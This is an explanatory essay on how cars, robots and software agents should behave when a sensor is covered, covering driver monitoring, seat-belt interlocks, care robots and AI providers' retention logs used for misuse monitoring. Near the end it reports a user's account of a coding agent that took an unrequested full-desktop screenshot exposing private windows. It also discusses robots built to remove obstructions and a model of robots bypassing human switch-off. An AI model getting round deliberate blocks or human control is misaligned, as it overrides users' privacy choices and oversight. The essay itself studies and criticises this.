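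The warning is meant to stop distracted drivers from hitting people, so losing it can endanger pedestrians even when the driver is steering by hand. The EU rules allow this risk when a driver covers the camera, just as they do when a driver uses the off switch. Preventing the car from driving would reduce the risk, but it would also strand people whose camera had failed. Disabling a convenience such as lane centring is easier to justify.

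### The danger of handing back the steering

Refusing to start the assistance is safe because the driver is already steering. Ending it while the car is moving is more dangerous because the car returns the steering to a driver it can no longer confirm is paying attention. That driver may have covered the lens for privacy and still be watching the road closely, or may have covered it to use a phone and be looking at their lap. The camera may also have lost the driver's face because they have collapsed over the wheel.

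If steering support stops suddenly, the driver may have little time to react. For a rough calculation, suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 130 km/h around a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. It is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the support stops at once and the wheels straighten, the car reaches the lane marking in about 1.1 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel will probably correct it without much thought, but one who is reading a message may not look up in time.

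UNECE requires the car to withdraw its help gradually after a failure, if that is safe, and to inform the driver. The handover must remain controllable and allow for the driver's reaction time. If the car reaches a system limit and begins to drift over a lane marking while the driver isn't steering, the system must avoid cutting steering support suddenly and keep helping as far as it can. If the driver accelerates beyond the maximum speed for assistance, the regulation suggests keeping steering support on while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The same precaution makes sense when the camera is covered.

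The car could begin a careful handover with a visible and audible warning that the camera is blocked and a request to put both hands on the wheel, while staying in its lane. Once the wheel sensors detected hands, it could reduce its steering effort over a few seconds so that the driver felt the change and gradually took over the steering. Hands on the wheel don't prove that the driver is looking at the road, but a driver who has just responded to a request is more likely to be alert than one who hasn't.

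If the car detects no hands on the wheel, fading out the steering only delays the moment when nobody is in control, so the car then needs to stop safely. Under the original Regulation 171, a driver could keep their hands off the wheel and ignore every warning for 25 seconds before the car has to begin its response to an unavailable driver. The car has up to 5 seconds to make the first request, 10 more to make a stronger one and another 10 to begin the response. The regulation also lets manufacturers skip stages, so a car that has lost its view of the driver can begin with the urgent alert. It could end the assistance within Euro NCAP's 10 seconds and go straight into an emergency stop if it still detects no hands.

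Gradual withdrawal carries its own risk, since the car keeps steering for longer without evidence of supervision. For a few seconds this is usually the smaller risk, because lane centring still works and the road ahead is the same one the car was handling before the camera was covered. The balance changes with time, as the car becomes more likely to meet something it can't handle. A fixed limit such as Euro NCAP's prevents a manufacturer from extending the handover until it amounts to ordinary driving.

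A driver may also fail to notice a slow fade and believe that the car is still steering. The warning matters as much as the timing. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes systems from Nissan and BMW that switched off without an alert when a key safety feature was disengaged. Volvo's system did the same when the driver unbuckled. IIHS calls these silent shutdowns dangerous because drivers may not realise that they need to take full control.

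### What cars have done

The same IIHS ratings directly compare how cars responded to a covered camera. In March 2024 the institute published results for 14 assistance systems from nine carmakers, rating one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Its engineers covered the monitoring camera's lens and, separately, obscured the driver's face. In both conditions, they expected the system not to switch on, and to issue an alert if it was already running.

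The two Ford systems, BlueCruise and a hands-on system, issued alerts immediately when the engineers covered the lens or the driver's face. BMW's system did not react to either. It could still detect when the driver's hands left the wheel, but a driver could cover the camera, rest their hands on the wheel and look elsewhere. The Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera and relied on detecting the driver's hands.

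A system that responded well to a covered camera was not necessarily safe in other ways. IIHS rated the Ford systems poor overall, and they did not detect when the driver's hands were holding a phone-sized foam block. General Motors' Super Cruise, rated only marginal overall in the GMC Sierra, was the only system that met all the requirements for handling a driver who ignores warnings. Those requirements were to slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help and prevent the driver from restarting the assistance for the rest of the drive.

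These results apply to particular models and software at the time of testing, and some manufacturers were already changing their systems through updates. The two Tesla systems, for example, ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall. Still, the tests showed that drivers of comparable cars on the same roads could cover the same kind of camera and get an instant alert in one car and no reaction in another. The standard has also risen since. In 2024 IIHS required only an alert when the camera was covered during a drive, while Euro NCAP's current protocol requires the assistance to end.

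According to Volvo's support page *Driver behavior detection*, two cameras follow the driver's head, posture and eyes without recording them. If something covers the cameras, a message appears on the instrument panel. Volvo also warns drivers not to cover them deliberately.

The page is less clear about what happens after the message. It says that blocking the system "can trigger a response" from other features, and that Pilot Assist, Volvo's steering assistance, can switch off if the driver seems unfocused or ignores requests to hold the wheel. It does not say whether a covered camera alone ends Pilot Assist, or how quickly. An owner who wants to tape over the lens for privacy can't tell from this what they would lose.

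Volvo says its emergency stop assist also depends on the driver-monitoring system. This feature can bring the car to a controlled stop when the driver is unable to continue, so someone who covers the cameras to avoid being watched may weaken a function that would help them if they fell ill at the wheel. A car can limit that loss by using other evidence, such as steering input, which it can still measure with the lens covered. Euro NCAP gives points for stopping the car when a long period without steering input suggests that the driver is unresponsive.

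## When should the machine refuse to work?

When someone covers the cabin camera, a car can end its steering assistance because a driver is there to take the wheel. Many machines have nobody to hand over to, so refusing to work withdraws the whole service. A robotaxi stays at the kerb, or a care robot leaves its user in bed. Refusing is sometimes right, but people have long found ways round machines that refuse.

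### What justifies a refusal

Refusal is easiest to defend when the machine can't work safely without the sensor. If a towel covers the lidar on a robotaxi's roof, the car may miss a cyclist. A warning light isn't enough, because nobody on board is driving. The risk also falls on the cyclist, who gains nothing from the towel and doesn't know it is there.

The machine should also consider whether the user can get the service another way. Someone refused a robotaxi can usually take a bus or a taxi with a driver, and loses only some time and money. Someone who needs help getting out of bed at three in the morning loses much more, because there may be nobody else to help.

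Refusal works better than a milder response when the sensor is essential, others bear the risk, and an alternative exists. People can't ignore a car that won't move the way they can ignore a warning, and anyone who wants the ride has a reason to take the towel off the sensor. Refusal is also a simple rule that users can learn in advance.

The cabin camera in the same robotaxi is a harder case. The car can drive without it, and the operator might want it mainly to notice a passenger who has collapsed or is damaging the seats. Refusing the ride would then protect the seats and the passenger who covered the lens, and neither is a strong reason to leave someone on the pavement. If strangers share the car, the camera may also protect them from each other, which makes refusal easier to justify.

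### Refusing to start and stopping midway

A machine that refuses to start usually leaves people in the same situation as before, free to uncover the sensor or make other plans. Once it has started a task, however, stopping immediately may be the most dangerous thing it can do. If a towel falls across the camera of a care robot that has lifted someone halfway from a bed to a wheelchair, the robot has to set the person down before it cuts its power.

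A robotaxi that brakes gently from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about seven seconds and 48 metres to stop, and it must sense the road throughout. If someone has covered only the cabin camera, the road sensors still work and the car can drive on and stop on a side street. If mud has blocked the forward camera, the car must stop sooner, using whatever its other sensors still detect. It may have to stop in its lane and risk a collision from behind. A machine that can't stop safely without a particular sensor therefore needs a working backup for that sensor before it sets off.

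Software agents also need safe stops. An agent moving files between two folders should finish or undo the current move before it stops. Otherwise, the user may lose the file.

Even a refusal to start can do harm. The camera may be broken rather than covered, and a person locked out of a robotaxi may be trying to get away from someone. Designers can add an emergency override for such cases, but if it is easy to use, it soon becomes the normal way to start the machine.

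### The car that wouldn't start

The United States once tried refusal on nearly every new car. Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s, and the airbags that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted were delayed. From 1972, most new cars instead had a light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), drivers silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

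NHTSA responded by requiring an ignition interlock on 1974 models from August 1973. The engine would start only if the people in front sat down first and then latched their belts or pulled them out by more than four inches. This order was meant to stop people from bypassing the system by knotting their belts or leaving them permanently fastened. If someone unbuckled during the journey, the car sounded a warning but kept running.

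Seat-belt interlocks increased belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities saw 59% of drivers wearing belts in cars with interlocks, compared with 28% in the previous year's cars, which had buzzers. A government survey in 19 cities found 67% and 28%, respectively. But the Transportation Research Board reports that the gains shrank as many drivers disconnected the system or found ways around it.

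NHTSA had some warning that drivers would disconnect seat-belt interlocks. In the one study it funded beforehand, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, about half with a reminder and 56% with an interlock. The difference between the reminders and the interlock was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. People rarely rewire rental cars, so the trial was bound to overstate the effect of any device that owners could unplug.

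The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* recounts that drivers could defeat the interlock in some models by unplugging it. The interlock could also keep a car from starting when no one had done anything wrong, because the weight sensor in the passenger seat could register a bag of groceries as an unbelted person. Manufacturers had fitted a bypass button for such faults, but the button sometimes failed too.

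Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, about a year after it began. The new law barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver switched on the ignition. NHTSA instead required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a 1976 study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with that reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

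The backlash therefore deprived NHTSA of a useful alert as well as the interlock. The Transportation Research Board notes that more than two decades later, the agency turned down a petition for stronger reminders because it had no authority to require longer audible warnings. Observed belt use still rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992, as most states made wearing belts compulsory.

The seat-belt interlock is an imperfect guide to blinded sensors because it met none of the conditions that make refusal easy to defend. A car drives just as well with the belt unfastened, the unbelted person bears most of the risk, and a driver whose car won't start may have no other way to get to work. Refusal is easier to defend for a robotaxi with a covered lidar, but it would cause the same practical trouble if the robotaxi's detector mistook rain for a towel as often as the seat sensor mistook groceries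 for a passenger.

Timing may have added to the resentment. Research cited by the Transportation Research Board suggests that most drivers fasten their belts after starting the engine, so an interlock that checks the belt at ignition obstructs people who were about to buckle up. A home robot could make the same mistake by refusing to switch on until its owner opens the camera shutter, even though it doesn't need the camera until it starts to move.

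### Why workers defeat machine guards

A lathe or milling machine often has an interlock that stops it when a worker opens the door around the cutting tool and keeps it from running until the door is shut. Many workers defeat the interlock even though they are trained and the danger is obvious.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers, examines how often people tamper with these devices and why. It draws on 940 questionnaires from safety engineers, inspectors and other specialists at the insurers' training centres. Inspectors also documented 202 cases of tampering in detail and asked the operators for their views.

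The specialists estimated on average that 37% of protective devices in metalworking companies were defeated, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are experts' impressions, not counts. DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, gives the 37% as a share of machines, which is a different quantity because one machine can have several devices. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) describes a later survey that also suggests the practice is common. The 840 safety specialists questioned between 2019 and 2022 estimated that more than a quarter of machines had defeated devices.

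DGUV reports that most of the machines in the documented cases of tampering were recent and carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European safety rules, so old equipment doesn't explain the tampering. Some suppliers even described how to defeat the safety device and provided the spanner to do it.

Workers tampered with guards more because of the work than out of recklessness. The specialists named troubleshooting 423 times and machine setup 372 times as tasks that made tampering necessary, compared with 143 times for normal automatic running. A worker trying to find out why a part keeps jamming needs to watch the machine move, and a closed door can hide the fault. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had special modes nobody could use without defeating a guard.

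Defeating a guard could also speed up the work, and managers often tolerated it. Operators rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did, so they saw a clear benefit and little risk. In a small British study by HSE, the government's workplace safety regulator, both managers and operators regarded the practice as the norm.

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for these interlocks, designers first consider, task by task, whether the guard gives workers a reason to defeat it, such as blocking their view of the part or slowing the job. If they find a reason, they try to remove it, often by adding a mode in which the machine runs slowly with the door open while the worker holds down a button. They make the interlock harder to defeat only if a reason remains. They can hide the switch, fix it with screws that ordinary tools won't turn, or code it so that a spare key from the toolbox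 won't work.

That order makes sense because a stronger lock doesn't clear the jammed part. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from the body that represents German workplace safety interests in standardisation, likewise traces much of the tampering to machines with no safe way to set them up or fix faults. The engineer Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, recalls at least two machines that protective devices had made unusable, so their operators had to either defeat the devices or stop production.

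For each sensor, designers of robots and cars can ask which ordinary activities give people a reason to cover it. For a care robot, these would include undressing, washing and having visitors. If the robot can leave the room during those activities, its owner has less reason to put a towel over it, so the designers have less need to discourage this by making the robot refuse to work.

### When refusal lowers the risk

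Whether a refusal protects people depends on what users do next. They may uncover the sensor, as the designer hoped, but they may also trick the machine into running or do the job without it in a more dangerous way.

An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a home robot carries pans of hot food to the table. With a working camera, it causes one scald per 10,000 trips. With the camera covered, it can still move slowly using its lidar, but it causes three scalds per 10,000 trips. If the robot refuses and its frail owner carries the pan instead, the rate is five per 10,000.

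If everyone uncovers the camera when the robot refuses, refusal cuts the rate from three to one. If nobody does, it raises the rate from three to five. The two effects cancel out when half of the owners uncover it, since the average of one and five is three. In general, refusal lowers the risk only if the share of people who restore the sensor is greater than

(*w* − *d*) / (*w* − *g*)

where *g* is the risk with the sensor working, *d* is the risk if the machine carries on with less, and *w* is the risk of whatever people do when they neither restore the sensor nor get the machine's help safely. The formula assumes that *w* is greater than *d*. If the owner has a neighbour who carries pans more safely than a half-blind robot, refusal lowers the risk even if every camera stays covered.

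A refusal can do more harm if owners bypass it than if they stop using the robot. A robot that detects a cover can slow down, but one whose owner has fooled its cover detector may travel at full speed without being able to see. Suppose such robots cause nine scalds in 10,000 trips, and every owner who keeps the camera covered also fools the detector. Three quarters of owners would then have to uncover the camera before refusal did any good.

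Unplugging the seat-belt interlock did less harm, because it left an unbelted driver no worse off than one in an older car. Every driver who buckled up because of the interlock was therefore a gain. Congress removed it because of complaints, even though it was still getting many drivers to wear belts. A designer who calculates the injuries correctly may still have to remove a refusal if enough people find it intolerable.

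### Consent to a camera people can't do without

Refusal can also weaken a user's consent to monitoring. Suppose a woman who lives alone can get out of bed only with her robot's help, and the robot won't lift her unless its camera is on. If she presses "I agree" on its screen, that shows very little about whether she accepts the camera, because the alternative is staying in bed. The more essential the service, the less her consent can justify what the company does with the pictures.

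EU data protection law reflects this worry. Under Article 7(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation, whether consent is free depends partly on whether a company made its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need.

The best reply is that the justification for a necessary sensor doesn't depend on consent. If the robot needs its camera to find the edge of the mattress, lifting the user without it could break her hip. That limit would apply even if the company had no interest in her data. Refusing to lift her without the camera therefore doesn't pressure her into accepting it, any more than a surgeon pressures a patient by refusing to operate in the dark.

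The reply covers only what the task needs, which is for the robot to see the mattress for the minute or so that the lift takes. The robot doesn't need to store the images, send them to the manufacturer or keep watching after she is in the chair. A company that makes the lift conditional on those extras is using her dependence to obtain data, even if it calls the arrangement a safety requirement.

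Sometimes the blocked sensor reduces the risk but isn't essential, and only the user is at risk. Suppose the robot can lift her using only its touch sensors but is slightly more likely to bruise her. She may reasonably accept that risk, and refusing to lift her overrides a choice that competent adults normally make for themselves. The objection to refusing is strongest here, and a company that still insists on it should at least make sure that a human carer can come instead.

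### AI models that require a log

Providers of AI models now set a similar condition for business customers. When a company uses a model over the internet, the provider often keeps a log of the prompts and responses for a while to check for misuse. This log serves as a monitoring sensor. Under zero data retention, an arrangement for customers with strict confidentiality duties, the provider agrees to go without that sensor and doesn't store the prompts and responses once it has answered.

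Automated checks on each request can continue, but they can miss patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) likewise argues that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, as when an agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.

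The possible victims are third parties, the owners of attacked systems, who have no say in whether the attacker's account keeps a log. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

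Anthropic's terms come closest to a plain refusal. Since June 2026 the company has required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, and it does not offer zero data retention for them by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six of these models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is open only to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a request to Fable 5 with retention switched off returns an error saying that retention must be on.

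The refusal is narrow. Customers can turn on retention for one workspace (a separate area of their account) without changing the others, and they can keep using older Claude models with zero data retention. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, though a small group of approved reviewers may see flagged ones. Each viewing is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter.

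The error appears when a request arrives, so this is mainly a refusal to start. But an agent typically sends many requests during a task. An administrator who switched off retention halfway through could leave the agent unable to continue, with a database half updated.

OpenAI's terms leave more to its discretion. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned of possible limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention. OpenAI's developer documentation of November 2026 reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers after written notice. OpenAI may then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires a review. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks,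 it may instead keep flagged content and have staff read it.

Customers who want OpenAI's specialised security models must apply through a vetting programme called Daybreak. Approval does not include zero data retention. If requests to GPT-6 Cyber fail, OpenAI advises approved customers who use zero data retention to check that they have set up Private Safety Processing. This implies that these customers can't use the model without it.

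With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI tries to keep monitoring use without reading the content. The customer stores the prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls, automated systems search them for patterns, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of any alert. Anthropic has built a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it entered public beta in November. The system sends alerts to the customer's own staff, which is useful when someone has stolen a bank's login details but is a weaker check when the customer itself is misusing the model.

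Both companies had commercial reasons to look for an alternative. Anthropic predicted in a risk report that compulsory retention would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Forlini reports that more companies are looking to open models, which they can run on their own computers (*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, 2026). Customers who switch to these models are no longer covered by the provider's checks on single requests, which had continued under zero data retention.

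Less than three months after the retention rule took effect, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced the new system, which the company designed with more than 100 customers. Many of them accepted the safety argument but could not easily let an outside company hold their data. Until the system is ready for them, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its Fable models for internal work with zero data retention, which temporarily lifts the refusal for some of the customers who had the most reason to avoid it.

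## When can it carry on, and may it look another way?

People often cover sensors that have nothing to do with safety. A machine that loses one of these can carry on as before, and one that loses a more important sensor can often keep most of its functions. It is harder to say whether the machine may try to get the missing information another way.

### When nothing needs to change

Suppose a robot vacuum navigates by lidar and has a camera only so that its owner can check on the house from work. If someone tapes over the lens, the owner loses the pictures but the vacuum can still clean, so it has no reason to stop or issue a warning. The same is true if the camera only collects pictures to help the manufacturer improve its products.

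Similar cases arise in software. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026) describes an opt-in feature on Apple computers that logs what the user does across applications and websites to give ChatGPT more context. If the user later turns it off, answers may be less personal, but nobody is in danger, so ChatGPT should keep answering without nagging them to turn it back on.

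Designers can check whether the system should continue by listing every function that uses the sensor and asking who could get hurt if that function stopped. The list has to be complete and up to date. For example, a software update might start using the vacuum's camera to detect stairs, and tape over the camera could then cause the vacuum to fall down them.

An operator that calls its record-keeping a safety measure should be able to name the injury the records prevent. A recording that only helps settle an insurance claim doesn't prevent an injury.

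### Matching functions to sensors

If some functions need the lost sensor, the machine can keep running with reduced capabilities. Its designers must first list the sensors each function uses. When a sensor goes blind, the software looks up the functions that use it, stops those that can't work safely without it, and sets tighter limits on the rest. Similarly, under the UN rules for assisted driving, a car stays in its lane after it can no longer detect the driver's eyes.

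A hypothetical home robot has a camera, a microphone, a lidar that scans just above the floor, a bumper, and touch sensors in its arms. Its owner hangs a towel over the camera.

| Function | Other sensors it can use | With the camera covered | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Microphone | Continues | The robot can't see gestures or recognise faces |
| Movement | Lidar, bumper | Continues slowly | No stairs, no hot or heavy loads |
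| Lifting a person | Touch sensors | Normally stops | The robot first finishes or reverses a lift already under way |
| Fall detection | Microphone | Mostly lost | The robot may hear a crash or a cry but will miss a quiet fall |

Speech still works almost fully when the camera is blocked, but the robot can't or shouldn't carry out some spoken requests. It can still tell its owner the time. It can't fetch the right pills if it needs the camera to read the label, and it shouldn't read out a private message because it assumes the person in the room is its owner. The map therefore has to cover whole tasks as well as the robot's separate components.

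The robot can keep moving because slowing down makes up for some of what it can't see. Suppose it normally travels at 0.8 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs about 56 centimetres to stop. At 0.2 metres per second it needs 8 centimetres, and it hits anything it fails to detect with a sixteenth of the energy. But a low lidar beam passes under a tabletop and can't detect a step down, so the robot should stay on one floor and keep well away from the stairs. Slowing down also delays the robot in an emergency, since reaching someone 10 metres away takes 50 seconds instead of 12.5.

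Lifting is different because moving slowly doesn't help the robot see where to put its arms. Li and colleagues point out in their review of active perception that a robot can't reliably estimate where to grasp something if that region stays completely hidden, and that better software can't fully replace evidence the robot never gathered. The robot can continue to lift people only if its designers have shown that touch alone is good enough and its owner has accepted any extra risk of bruising.

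The loss of fall detection is the easiest to overlook. The microphone still works, so the software could report that fall detection is "on", even though someone who slides quietly from a chair to the carpet would get no help. The reduced function should have a different name, because it catches only some falls rather than most.

The towel also removes the robot's backup for the lidar. If the lidar then fails, only the bumper is left, and the robot should stop where it is. A good map therefore covers combinations of lost sensors as well as single losses.

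### Sensors that reveal less

The robot could keep more functions if people could choose something between a clear picture and no picture. Many of the older adults in the frailty study described earlier objected more to a recognisable image than to being monitored, so they might accept a blurred view even if they would refuse an ordinary camera.

Researchers first used human operators to test how much a blurred view impairs a robot's work. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) gave 18 people four minutes to put three objects into a box by steering a two-armed robot from behind a barrier. Each person worked with a clear view, a view that showed only plain boxes in place of the objects, and an obscured view. The obscured view merged the image into patches of false colour, which hid printed text but kept the outlines of objects.

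The operators placed about as many objects with the obscured view as with the clear one. They rated the obscured view slightly harder to use, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale, but 2.06 points better for privacy. With only 18 people, the study could have missed a modest loss of performance. Still, the result makes sense, because gripping a pill bottle requires seeing its shape but not reading the name on its label.

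Butler and colleagues also asked the operators to spy. The operators pushed objects around and held them up to the camera to see the labels. This doubled their scores on a quiz about private details in the scene when the view was clear, but brought no significant gain when it was obscured.

With a software filter, the user still has to trust that the clear picture isn't stored or shared. Xia, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Pose Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction*, avoided this by covering the camera lens with one to three layers of freezer bag, so that it captured people only as blurry shadows. A neural network sharpened the shadows, and existing software then estimated the positions of body parts such as elbows and knees.

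With two layers, the system found 96% as many body points as the software found in a clear image taken at the same moment, and about 90% of the points it found were within 10 pixels of their position there. With three layers, the figures were 95% and 89%. On the same pictures, tools designed for haze or dim light placed no more than 7% of their points within 10 pixels.

A freezer bag costs almost nothing, and its owner can see that it is there. But the evidence comes from two actors who read, drank and exercised at distances of 2 and 4 metres, and precision was lower in cluttered rooms. Neither actor fell, so the study doesn't show that the system could detect a fall. Xia and colleagues measured privacy with a score for image quality and did not test whether a viewer could recognise the actors.

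Later work hides chosen things and leaves the rest of the picture clear. In *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the user writes a rule such as "never show a laptop, medication or a person". Software looks for those objects in each new frame and blurs them or blacks them out. It then calculates a minimum probability that the whole video so far complies with the rule. If this falls below the user's limit, the software hides more.

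The researchers ran the method on an indoor robot, a ground robot and a drone. The stated guarantee was 81% for the indoor robot and 84% for the ground robot. The ground robot drove the same way with the filter as without it. In tests on image collections, the method hid 80% to 97% of the private objects.

A guarantee of 81% allows up to a 19% chance that something private appeared at least once, which many people would find too high in a bedroom. The guarantee also weakens over time, because the software multiplies it by its certainty about each new frame. In the paper's worked example, a guarantee of 0.8 for the earlier frames and a certainty of 0.7 for the latest one give 0.56. Even if the software were 99.9% certain about every frame, the guarantee would drop to about 82% after 200 frames, the length of the longest test videos, or 33 seconds at six frames per second. Staying above 80%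 for an hour would require a certainty of about 99.999% per frame.

The search is also slow. Searching one frame for one kind of object took 159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 69 on a graphics chip, or roughly 6 and 14 frames per second. The time grows in proportion to the number of kinds, so an ordinary processor applying a rule with three kinds would handle only about two frames per second. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel nearly 40 centimetres between those frames.

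Choi and colleagues also found that hiding more private objects covered up more of the useful ones, with a clear decline once the rule listed five kinds. A rule can also disable a function completely. The indoor robot's rule hid every person, so a fall detector using the filtered video could not detect falls. A household that wants fall detection would do better with a rule that hides only faces, or with the freezer bag if someone could show that it works for falls.

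### Pauses and blocks on a screen

Software agents can often avoid the problem by not watching during the most sensitive moments. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, when a website requires a login, the agent pauses and prompts the user to take control of its browser. It captures no screenshots while the user types the password, and it tries to continue once the user hands back control.

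This pause does little harm because the agent has nothing to do while it can't see, whereas a robot that turned off its cameras halfway across a room would still be moving. The protection ends when the agent starts looking again, and the page after a login may show a bank balance or a medical result. A user who wants to keep that information from the agent has to finish the task alone.

Sometimes another program blinds the system. Recall, a feature of Microsoft Windows, takes screenshots every few seconds. In 2025, the messaging app Signal added a setting that blocks screenshots of its window, on by default on Windows 11. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog, says the purpose is to protect messages from Recall. The rest of the computer works as before, and Recall has a gap in its record. Nobody's safety depends on that record, so Recall should carry on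 unchanged.

Security Affairs' *New Signal update stops Windows from capturing user chats* reports that Signal's block on screen capture may interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, which some visually impaired people need to use a computer. Signal lets users turn the block off after a warning and a confirmation. This is a reasonable remedy, but it also lets Recall capture their chats again. Even with the block on, the other person in a conversation can still take a screenshot, as Signal's *Screen Security* notes.

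An AI agent that works from screenshots would probably see a blank rectangle where Signal's window should be. It can carry on with the user's other windows and tell the user it can't read the messages. It shouldn't look for another way to read them, because the window is blank on purpose.

### Showing what has been lost

Dropping a function without telling the user can be more dangerous than never having offered it. A woman who wrongly believes that her robot can still detect falls may leave her phone in the kitchen instead of keeping it in her pocket. The insurance institute that tested driver assistance made the same complaint about cars that stopped steering without an alert.

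*Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of how a robot might show the state of its sensors. In a first survey, 90 people rated how much they would worry about 12 imagined home assistants. They worried more about machines that were freer to move and handle things. Focus groups with 22 other people then produced 86 ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. Of these, 33 physically prevented the sensor or connection from working, for example with a shutter or by unplugging a cable. The other 53 only signalled that it was off, for example with a light, sound or gesture.

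In the second survey, 1,720 people each rated one of the 86 ideas, 20 people per idea. A physical cover over the camera was rated highest for privacy, and eight of the ten best-rated ideas overall physically prevented the sensing. Focus group members said that a light is only as reliable as the company that made it. "It obviously requires some trust in the company", one said, while another valued a physical barrier even when the company was untrustworthy.

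The ranking is rough. People rated the ideas from one-sentence descriptions without meeting a robot, 80 of the 86 ideas got similar scores, and opinions of the same idea differed widely. The clearest failures were measures that people didn't believe would work, such as parking the robot against a pillow to muffle its microphone.

Windl and colleagues asked whether people felt that the robot protected their privacy, but not whether they knew which kinds of help they had given up. A closed shutter reassures people about their privacy without showing them what help they have lost. When the shutter closes, the robot should therefore say in plain words what it can and can't do, for instance that it can still hear its owner but won't notice a quiet fall. A list on its screen could then show which functions are working, in case the owner forgets or a carer arrives later. Some focus group members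 preferred sound to a light when the robot is out of sight, for example under a sofa.

They also noticed that there is hardly any way to restart the robot if the microphone, camera and internet connection are all off. The robot needs at least one control that works without them, such as a large button.

### Working around the cover

Several members of the focus groups wanted a robot that couldn't switch its own sensors back on. One proposed a lock on the outside of the robot's box so that it couldn't open the lid. There is some reason for this precaution, because engineers do build robots to work around anything that blocks their view. Li and colleagues describe robots that drive to a better position, or push and turn objects to expose what is behind them. If the software treats a towel like any other object in the way, the robot succeeds at its task by removing it.

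The same can happen without arms. *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, posted by a user on OpenAI's forum in June 2026, describes such a case with Codex, the company's coding agent. When its usual way of capturing a window failed, the agent took a screenshot of the whole desktop without asking or telling the user. The screenshot included a private browser window and went into the conversation transcript, where the user found it by chance. This is one person's account, and the original capture seems to have failed by accident, but an agent with the same fallback would also get round a deliberate block.

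Even without a rule telling it to remove covers, a robot may look at people more than it needs to. In *Robots as AI Double Agents*, Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) simulated a robot that had to reach a goal while people stood or sat nearby. Its planner normally chose the shortest path. With three people opposite, the robot's camera had someone's head in view for about a quarter of the way, because the planner had no instruction to point the camera elsewhere.

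The researchers then changed how the planner measured distance. In one version, it counted each metre travelled with a head in view as half a metre and every other metre as two. The camera had people in view for more than 58% of the path, yet the average path was less than 1.4 times as long as before, so an owner might never notice the detour. Reversing the weights cut the time with people in view to under 0.25% while keeping the paths fairly short.

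Shome and colleagues gave the simulated robot the position of every head, which a real robot would have to detect. They note that a robot that avoids someone is also tracking them. A coarse sensor such as a lidar may be enough for this tracking, since the robot needs a person's position but not what they are doing.

That suggests the robot may use its remaining sensors for the tasks it is still doing, but not to recover what the cover was there to hide. It can use lidar to avoid the bed. It shouldn't lift the towel, drive to where a second camera has a view of the bed, or turn on a radio sensor that can detect breathing through a wall. If the radio sensor was already running and the owner knew about it, it can stay on.

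The limit matters less when the sensor faces the road. A towel over a robotaxi's roof lidar doesn't protect anyone's privacy, so the car may use all its other sensors to stop safely. It may also wash mud off its lens without asking, since nobody put the mud there on purpose.

### Why a helpful robot should ask

A simple model gives a reason for a robot to stop watching when its owner puts a towel over its camera, even if the robot doesn't value privacy for its own sake. This addresses an objection a designer might raise, that the robot exists to help its owner and so should keep watching if it calculates that doing so would do more good than harm.

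*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims only to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person's control, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Putting a towel over a camera fits this model well, with watching as the action and the towel as the off switch.

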